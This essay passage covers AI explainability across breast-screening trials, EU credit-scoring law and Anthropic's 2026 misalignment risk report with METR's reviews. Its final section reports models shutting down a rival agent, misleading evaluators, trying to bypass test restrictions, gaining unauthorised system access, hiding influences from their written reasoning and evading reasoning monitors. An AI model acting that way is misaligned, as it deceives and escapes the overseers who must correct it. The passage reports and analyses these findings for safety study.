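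Breast screening matters ethically, and the MASAI trial provides some evidence on the remaining questions. Two radiologists, who can give reasons for what they see, needed nearly twice as many readings as AI-supported screening and found fewer cancers. But the trial did not include an interpretable model, so it doesn't show whether one would have done as well. Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the Norwegian data, several AI systems were about equally accurate overall, but they may still have disagreed about individual women. If they agreed, they might be missing the same kinds of cancer. A patient can also question a specialist, ask for a second opinion and be told that her case is unusual, whereas Transpara returned only a score and some marks.

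### What critics of testing can still say

A tool can get worse after it has passed its test. Commenting on the *Science* article in Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin* (2021), Thomas Neumuth of Leipzig University said the main problem with black-box models is that they respond unpredictably to data unlike those they learned from. Explanations might sometimes reveal such a failure, but monitoring is more dependable, and Lång and colleagues consider monitoring necessary for routine use.

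Monitoring can be slow and inconclusive. Suppose a clinic screens 25,000 women a year and normally has 40 interval cancers among them. If a software update raised the rate by 20 percent, the clinic would have 48. It would have to wait two years for the count, and even then it could not be sure that anything was wrong, because a count of 40 often varies by six or more from year to year. The clinic can check the share of high scores much sooner. At MASAI's rate of 7.2 percent, about 150 examinations a month would score 10. A jump to 190 would be a clear warning, but the clinic would not know from that number whether the software, the X-ray machine or the women being screened had changed.

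An average can also hide failures in a small group. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers of most types, but only 31 invasive lobular cancers, compared with 40 in the standard group. These cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference may be due to chance, and even a trial of this size has too few cases to tell. Women with high scores may have benefited while some with lower scores fared worse because only one radiologist read their images. The trial can't test this directly, because nobody ran the tool on the standard group's images at the time. The researchers planned to store the trial's mammograms for testing updated software, and they could also use them to investigate this question.

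Other objections concern values, and no trial can settle them. The 20 percent margin allowed for some additional interval cancers in exchange for less work. At the rates the trial later observed, the margin amounts to about 19 more interval cancers among 53,000 women, while the tool saved about 970 hours of radiologists' time. The designers were prepared to accept up to one more interval cancer for roughly every 50 hours saved. The result was better, but they had to choose the margin before they knew the result. The cut-off for a second reader involves a similar choice. Lowering it from 10 to 9 would have added 3,212 readings in the first analysis, or about 64 hours, and might have caught a few more cancers.

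Explaining individual scores would not reveal the margin or the cut-off, because people chose both outside the model. Disclosure would, and the MASAI researchers published both in their protocol. In this respect they were more open than the Polish ministry was about its target sizes for the profiles. Ross argues that people must keep making such value judgements however trustworthy the AI is.

Patients may also want a reason for what happened to them. Peter Dabrock, a theologian and former chair of the German Ethics Council, told the Science Media Center that a person must be able to justify the decision whatever the algorithm concluded. Robert Ranisch, a medical ethicist at the University of Potsdam, thinks a patient would usually prefer a more reliable diagnosis to a better explanation, but that doctors need some transparency to inform her properly.

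In MASAI, a radiologist could explain a recall by showing the woman what had been seen on her mammogram. If a woman with an interval cancer asks why only one radiologist read her images, the clinic can tell her that her score was below 10 and that women screened this way did about as well as others. That justifies the policy, but it doesn't explain why her score was low. A radiologist can also re-examine her old images. In earlier studies, 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers had already shown highly suspicious signs at the previous screening, so some of these women would learn that a radiologist had missed something visible.

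Some clinicians may refuse to use a tool they can't understand. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should consider this preference. An accurate tool doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it, as the breast radiologists at Urbanside mostly did. Radiologists in the MASAI trial did use their tool, but the trial built it into their work and halved the number of readings for most women.

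### When a test can take the place of an explanation

Testing works well in breast screening because results can eventually be checked against whether the patient had cancer. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot is cancer, and most of the dangerous cancers that screening misses will cause symptoms. Amsterdam had no comparable way to test Smart Check, because the tool's labels rested on investigators' own judgement.

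The test also has to resemble how the tool will be used. It should compare the whole workflow with existing practice, involve the people who will use the tool, and include enough of the patients it will be used for. MASAI did this for one screening programme, with one type of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the researchers want other countries to confirm the results and had not finished analysing the costs. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce AI-supported screening. A region that adopts a different product, or lets less experienced radiologists read alone, can't assume it will get the same results as MASAI.

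After the test, the deployer has to use the tool only with the task, version and cut-off that have been checked, or check again when one of them changes. It needs to monitor scores and outcomes, and someone must have the authority to bring back the second reader if either gets worse. It should also disclose who chose the cut-off and what trade-off they accepted.

How much the tool decides alone also matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds good arguments against autonomous black boxes but not against every medical tool that lacks explanations. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination, and a radiologist decided whether to recall each woman. The trial therefore provides no evidence about letting software clear women without a human reader.

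Even a well-tested tool may be unsuitable when people compete for something scarce. Babic and colleagues give the example of a system that decides which patients with kidney damage get one of a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model there, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients should be able to know the rules in advance. Transpara is also used to ration a second radiologist's attention, but women screened with it did about as well on average as those whose mammograms were always read by two radiologists. A patient who is refused dialysis goes without the treatment, and a trial showing that the system saves more lives overall would not explain why she was passed over.

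## Credit scores before the EU Court: what must be explained, and by whom

People who fail an automated credit check in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation of their own result. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settle who must provide it and roughly what it must contain. In 2023 the Court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so the company that calculates the score must account for it. In 2025 it ruled that such a company must explain in plain language how it used the person's data, and that sending a formula is not enough. Where an employee has a real say in the decision, the EU relies mainly on a separate law, the AI Act, most of whose duties for credit scoring will not apply until December 2027.

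### When a score is already a decision

Both cases concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, she can normally demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

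A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets and argued that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether Article 22 applied.

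In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. Whether the score significantly affected OQ depended on how lenders used it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that a score counts as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

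The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. OQ would then have been left without an explanation from either company. The judgment puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information, but a bank whose own procedure is fully automated has that duty too.

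SCHUFA's scoring is also unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court saw only one German provision that might authorise it and seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the German judges.

The right to human intervention is harder to apply when two companies are involved. A SCHUFA employee can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan, and the loan officer who can grant it may not know why the score is low. The Court did not explain how the two should work together.

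### How much reliance is enough

The Court's conclusion rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave, as a 2023 comment on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog points out. The Court set no threshold for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another.

To decide how heavily a bank relies on credit scores, a court would have to ask what the bank does when an applicant's file contradicts her score, for example because the agency has confused her with someone of the same name who has debts. The bank's refusal rate can't answer this, just as a low override rate doesn't prove automation bias.

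The same reasoning might extend to systems that an organisation runs itself. Polish counsellors left more than 96 percent of profiles unchanged, so a court could well ask whether the program had in effect made the decision. The CJEU did not answer that question in the SCHUFA case, which concerned a score that one company passes to another. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

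The SCHUFA judgment mainly serves transparency, one of the three demands people make of algorithmic systems. It determines which company must disclose information, and it stops two companies from sending an applicant back and forth. It does not settle what counts as a good explanation.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

That question reached the Court from Vienna. A mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman the judges call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

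It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This did not help her understand her score, and it may not have been true of the assessment that lost her the contract, since the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. In the terms used for medical AI above, the explanation was probably not faithful.

An Austrian federal court ruled against the agency in October 2019, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated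 with the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU reasoned that people can't effectively contest an automated decision, as Article 22 allows, without understanding the reasons for it. The court therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The credit agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", which amounts to a requirement of faithfulness, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. If the phone company received a different result from the one CK saw, the agency has to explain the difference.

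The company must also be concise and use language CK can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step of the calculation meets this requirement. The expert's list would have been more useful to another expert than to her. But the judges added that a company can't avoid its duty to explain because its calculations are complex.

They suggested that a national court could, for example, find it sufficient for a company to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and even the invented bank with the published neural network could provide one. It could run the refused application again with €2,000 less debt and, if the network then approved the loan, tell the applicant so. Nobody would have to interpret the network's weights, and the statement would be faithful to the model because it reported the model's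 own output.

The explanation could still be selective. If the network would also have approved her with a different postcode, a bank that wanted to avoid discussing postcodes could truthfully mention only her debts. The duty to make clear which data it used limits this kind of evasion, because the bank would have to list the postcode. German law goes a little further and forbids credit scores based exclusively on addresses. But an applicant who learns that the bank used her postcode still doesn't know how much it mattered unless the bank tells her, voluntarily or because it is forced to.

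The judgment mainly serves explainability. It also requires some transparency, but not interpretability. A lender may use a model that nobody can read as long as the lender can explain the results. This makes sense for applicants, because any benefit from a simpler model would go mostly to the lender, who could more easily give an accurate explanation and prove it was accurate.

### Who may see the trade secret

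If people have no automatic right to the formula, they can't easily find out whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court worried that a company could then give false information with little risk. CK can check the data about herself, but a few clear sentences from the agency aren't enough for her to check whether it used the data as it claims.

The CJEU ruled that a company that considers information a trade secret must hand it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides whether she may see some or all of it. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow this, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. It applied the same principle to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list.

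The law firm CMS summed up the judgment as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it" in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025). This is good advice for a company writing to an applicant, but the company may still have to disclose the algorithm to a regulator. A regulator could enter CK's data into the formula and see whether the result matches the score she received. This would be a much better check than any she could do herself, provided the regulator had the staff and expertise.

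It is also slow. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian federal court had first found in CK's favour, and the court in Vienna then had to decide exactly what she should receive. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract. Companies must inform people about automated decisions without waiting for a request, but someone who suspects that the information is wrong still has to complain.

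### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act covers credit scoring whether or not a person makes the final decision. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", along with many used in areas such as employment and public benefits. It divides the duties between the provider (its term for the developer) and the deployer. The table summarises the most relevant articles as adopted in 2024, with their current dates for credit scoring.

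| Article | Who must do what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider must make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions on its purpose, accuracy, limits and oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output | 2 December 2027 |
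| 26 | The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to suitable people, monitor the system, and tell people that it is using the system on them | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer must, on request, explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 |

All four articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a few days before that date. It postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

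The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the date on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* is still correct. But it is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed Article 6, which defines them, to December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, and no court has settled the point.

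Under the amended transitional rules, high-risk systems already in use before the new dates are also exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a bank that installs a scoring model in 2027 and does not significantly change its design has no such deadline.

Article 86 is most useful where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. If a loan officer really weighs a score against other evidence, the decision is not solely automated, and the right that CK relied on does not apply. The applicant could then ask the bank under Article 86 what part the system played. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It also excludes most medical tools, because it covers only the uses on one of the Act's lists, which does not include medical devices as such. It would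 therefore not entitle a woman screened with Transpara to an explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act could reopen the gap that the CJEU closed in the SCHUFA case. If an agency runs the model under its own authority and sells only the scores, the agency may legally be the deployer, while the bank takes the decision. Article 86 applies to decisions the deployer takes, so the agency and the bank could again each refer the applicant to the other for an explanation. A court could avoid this by treating the score as the agency's decision, as the CJEU did under the GDPR, but that reasoning works only if the bank relies heavily on the score.

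According to its recitals, the AI Act also does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably would not apply to a points rule like the first invented bank's. The GDPR, however, applies to automated decisions of any complexity.

### A proposal to loosen the data protection rules

The Omnibus on AI was part of a larger package, proposed by the European Commission in November 2025, that would also change the GDPR, including Article 22. Companies can already automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract. Under the Commission's proposal, they could claim this necessity even where a person could have made the decision. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects that a company could then justify automation simply by designing its service around it.

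The change may not become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early text from the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate such laws, appeared to have dropped it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin only once Parliament has its own position. For now, Article 22 and both judgments remain in force.

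### Whether people can do what oversight rules expect

Article 14 assumes that people can supervise an AI system if its provider designs it well. Ben Green disputed this kind of assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly cannot perform the tasks these policies give them, because they judge the quality of a system's advice poorly and often override it in the wrong cases. He also thought the policies do harm because the promise of human oversight makes a flawed system seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this before the system was introduced.

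The evidence for Green's first claim is strong but not uniform. Clinicians followed Jabbour's biased models, and Polish counsellors accepted results they thought were wrong. But staff in Allegheny County made up for many scores that were too low, and Urbanside's lung radiologists checked each mark against the scan. Unlike the others, they had advantages such as independent information or a practical way to check. These exceptions weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they strengthen the case for making each organisation show that its own staff can, because success depends so much on local conditions.

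The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, reached a similar conclusion in September 2025. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* lists assumptions that often prove false, including that staff have the authority to disagree, that they know what to do, and that explanations improve oversight. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. The clinicians chose the right treatment less often when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

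Unlike Green, the EDPS wants to repair human oversight, as one safeguard among several. It adopts four conditions from earlier research. The person in charge needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The last condition matters in lending. The EDPS describes a study by the Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness, which more time or a clearer explanation would not by itself have changed.

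Much of the guidance concerns working conditions. Organisations should give staff enough time for the kind of judgement they have to make, since deciding whether a photograph shows an offence takes longer than deciding whether it shows a driver. Staff must be able to override a result without fearing consequences from their employer. They need expertise in the field and training that includes practice on cases the system got wrong. Where a task has no clearly right answer, they also need criteria. The Polish counsellors in the EDPS's example were short of almost all of this.

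The EDPS also suggests practical checks. Auditors can look at how often staff accept the system's results and whether staff see its advice before forming their own view. A second person can review important decisions. Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray screening to keep staff alert, and immediately shows them whether they spotted the weapons. A lender could similarly insert invented applications whose scores are plainly wrong. If there are too many decisions to review individually, staff can check a sample, but the EDPS warns that this review happens after the harm is done.

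On credit scoring, the guidance goes further than either judgment. The EDPS notes that people often have no natural basis for judging a credit score independently, and sees clear advantages in models they can read, such as decision trees. A loan officer can't tell by looking at an applicant whether she will repay, so the officer may need interpretability more than the applicant does. A readable rule would at least let the officer notice when a score depends on an entry the officer knows is wrong.

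The EDPS has no authority over private lenders and states that the document is not a legal interpretation. It recommends that deployers treat a system as if it operated on its own when staff rely heavily on its advice. This resembles the CJEU's reasoning about SCHUFA, but it is only a recommendation.

### What the law leaves to the deployer

Some of the guidance has a counterpart in the AI Act. From December 2027, Article 26 will require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, so, like the American rules on insurance reviews, it sets no minimum. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, but the same article protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

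The bank therefore decides how many files an officer handles in a day, what targets she has, and what happens to her if a loan she approved despite a low score is not repaid. It also sets the score below which it refuses a loan, and decides whether the officer sees the score before or after she reads the file. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to prove that staff catch errors under their normal workload, which is the evidence Green asked for.

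Under the looser duty in the 2026 amendment, organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of it, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment also extended to deployers a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A bank may use such data, but doesn't have to, to compare how different groups fare under its scores and its officers' decisions, as Amsterdam did with nationality.

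Deployers will also have to keep their high-risk systems' logs for at least six months. The Act does not require a credit-scoring system to record how long an officer spent on each application. Unless the bank records this anyway, an investigator could not calculate an average time like the 1.2 seconds in Cigna's records.

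## Anthropic's risk report: explaining a model to its makers and to outsiders

Anthropic, an American company, develops the Claude large language models, which are neural networks that are trained on text and can now carry out long tasks on computers. It also uses them in its own research. A bank can ask a credit agency to explain a score, but Anthropic is both developer and deployer, so it has nobody else to ask. In August 2026 it judged that there was a "low" risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed in October, but mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It considered the evidence that they weren't misaligned to be far from adequate.

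### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

In Anthropic's first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from that summer's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report covers a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, and an unreleased one called Model 2. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* ("Mythos 5 'stops at nothing', 'deceives humans', 'eliminates rivals'"), Anthropic raised its rating to "low" because of how models behaved in tests designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. In one test, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. It also misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to bypass a test environment's restrictions.

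Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have undiscovered severe misalignment running through all of their behaviour. Anthropic gives four grounds for this claim: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. It judges that each ground alone shows only that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

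Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose two tests would each miss a misaligned model 30 times in 100. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it 9 times in 100. If they fail for the same reason, for example because the model recognises both as tests, both will miss it 30 times in 100, so the second test adds nothing.

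Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a related worry, that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Even a conclusion about what the model can't do would then depend on the model's cooperation. Evidence from inside the network would depend less on how the model behaves during tests.

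### Features and circuits inside a network

Anthropic's interpretability researchers aim to reverse-engineer language models into programs that people can understand, according to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where they publish their work. Like the researcher with the second bank's published weights, they can read every number in the network but have difficulty making sense of the numbers.

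A network consists of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number as the network processes text. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so the output of neuron 1 alone doesn't distinguish "cat" from "chair". Such combinations let the network represent more concepts than it has neurons, since 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at a time.

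Researchers call such a pattern a feature. To find features, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activity from a small number of patterns:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x is the list of the neurons' outputs, b is a fixed baseline, dᵢ is the pattern for feature i, and fᵢ, which is never negative, measures how strongly that feature is present. The training program looks for patterns that make the following total as small as possible:

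‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The rebuilt activity is x̂, so the first term is the error. The second term penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the three-neuron example, with a baseline of zero, the outputs (2, 1, 1) are the sum of the cat pattern (1, 1, 0) and the chair pattern (1, 0, 1). A larger λ produces a shorter and more readable list of features but leaves more of the activity unexplained.

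The autoencoder finds the patterns but doesn't label them, so researchers read the passages in which a feature is strongly active and guess what it represents. They can test the guess by changing the feature's strength. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic boosted a feature it had linked to the Golden Gate Bridge, after which Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant. This is better evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

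Features that work together to carry out a task form a circuit. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced what happened inside Claude as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Claude had selected "rabbit" by the break between the lines, and it wrote the second line to lead up to that word. The researchers had expected it to select a rhyme only at the end of that line.

A single circuit explains only part of a model, and researchers had trouble explaining more. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, methods that had worked on tiny networks failed on real language models, and different teams that mapped the same model found different features. The labels given to features were also less precise than they had seemed. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. For practical tasks such as detecting lies,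 simpler methods usually worked at least as well as methods that used features.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that networks seem opaque largely because people have used bad tools. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI's help, he now finds a single main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons. If that share holds across the network, about 92,000 of its 307,200 neurons still have no single main meaning that he can identify. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such work can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could still combine with others to contribute to a harmful plan.

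This matters more for Anthropic's purpose than for most others, because a company that wants to rule out hidden misalignment has to know that the parts of the model it hasn't understood contain nothing dangerous. An engineer who wants to explain one strange answer, by contrast, may need to find only one circuit.

### The interpretability team's new priorities

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to understand them completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier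 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Another is that the need has become more urgent. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know why. Lindsey also expects problems to become harder to catch by reading what a model writes, since more of its reasoning may not appear in the text.

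Translating a network's internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already uses such tools as a basis for monitoring deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The caution is justified because such a translation is a post-hoc explanation and may not be faithful. Researchers can test it by altering the activity it describes and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected. But a tool that passes such tests on ordinary behaviour could still fail on the rare behaviour that matters most, where there are few examples to test it on. An incomplete monitor can still reduce risk if it catches some harmful actions that other checks miss, even though nobody could use it to certify that a model is safe.

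### What models leave out of their written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text were faithful to how the model reached its answer, developers could read it to find out why the model did something. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the text is faithful, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

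The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions in two versions, one with a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system and giving the answer it had found there. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was included, the hint had probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would have mentioned the hint.

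Claude mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases on average, and R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also tried to improve faithfulness by training Claude on difficult tasks for which written reasoning is useful. This helped at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on a harder set.

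In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99 percent of the time. In five of the six training environments, they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 percent of cases and often invented a justification for the wrong answer instead.

How much this matters depends on what a developer wants to detect. Suppose a model repeats an unwanted behaviour ten times, and each time there is an independent 25 percent chance that its reasoning reveals the cause. Someone who reads the reasoning from all ten cases has a 94 percent chance of finding the cause. If the 25 percent is reduced to 2 percent, that chance falls to 18 percent. Reading the reasoning can therefore reveal a habit, but it is a poor safeguard against a harmful act that a model needs to commit only once.

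The experiment may also make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can use a hint to a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it may have to write out some of the steps to carry out a long, complicated plan, and a reader could then notice them.

This advantage may be shrinking, however. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that it could monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less well than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2026 it added that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's documentation by the blogger thezvi). None of these findings is a rate comparable to the 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because they concern what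 a model writes out and whether a monitor catches it, while Chen and colleagues tested whether a known influence appeared in the text.

### METR's judgement of the evidence

On 20 October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses the report's argument about misalignment. The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions.

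Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, its makers don't need to know whether it would try. This argument can be sound, but it weakens with each more capable model and eventually fails. The company then has to rely on the evidence that Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate. A clinic can test new screening software on old mammograms, but Anthropic has no collection of past catastrophes on which to test a model.

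The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could therefore have come away more reassured than someone who had seen the full version, without making any mistake in reasoning. A better understanding of neural networks would not have helped that reader.

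In an earlier review, in May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too small a sample, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but was persuaded by other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. Two parties can give the same rating for different reasons, and someone who sees only the rating won't know which reasons to check for the next model.

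### Why outside access is a separate matter

Anthropic struggles to understand its models mostly because they are complex, whereas the first obstacle for outsiders is secrecy. Even if Anthropic understood every circuit in Mythos 5, METR would still depend on what the company chose to show it. Publishing everything Anthropic had would let many more people look for mistakes, but outsiders would still understand the model no better than its makers do.

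Makers can also miss things that are neither secret nor hard to understand. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the models had written and done. The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's staff found them in August, while assembling material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

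Anthropic had had the evidence for months in a form that people could read, but there was too much of it to read through. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which would take a person about eight million hours to read at one minute each. An automated scan narrowed them to 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was probably the only practical way to cover so much material, but it meant Anthropic relied on one of its own models to check the conduct of its models.

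METR gained much deeper access for its next review. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that progress there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

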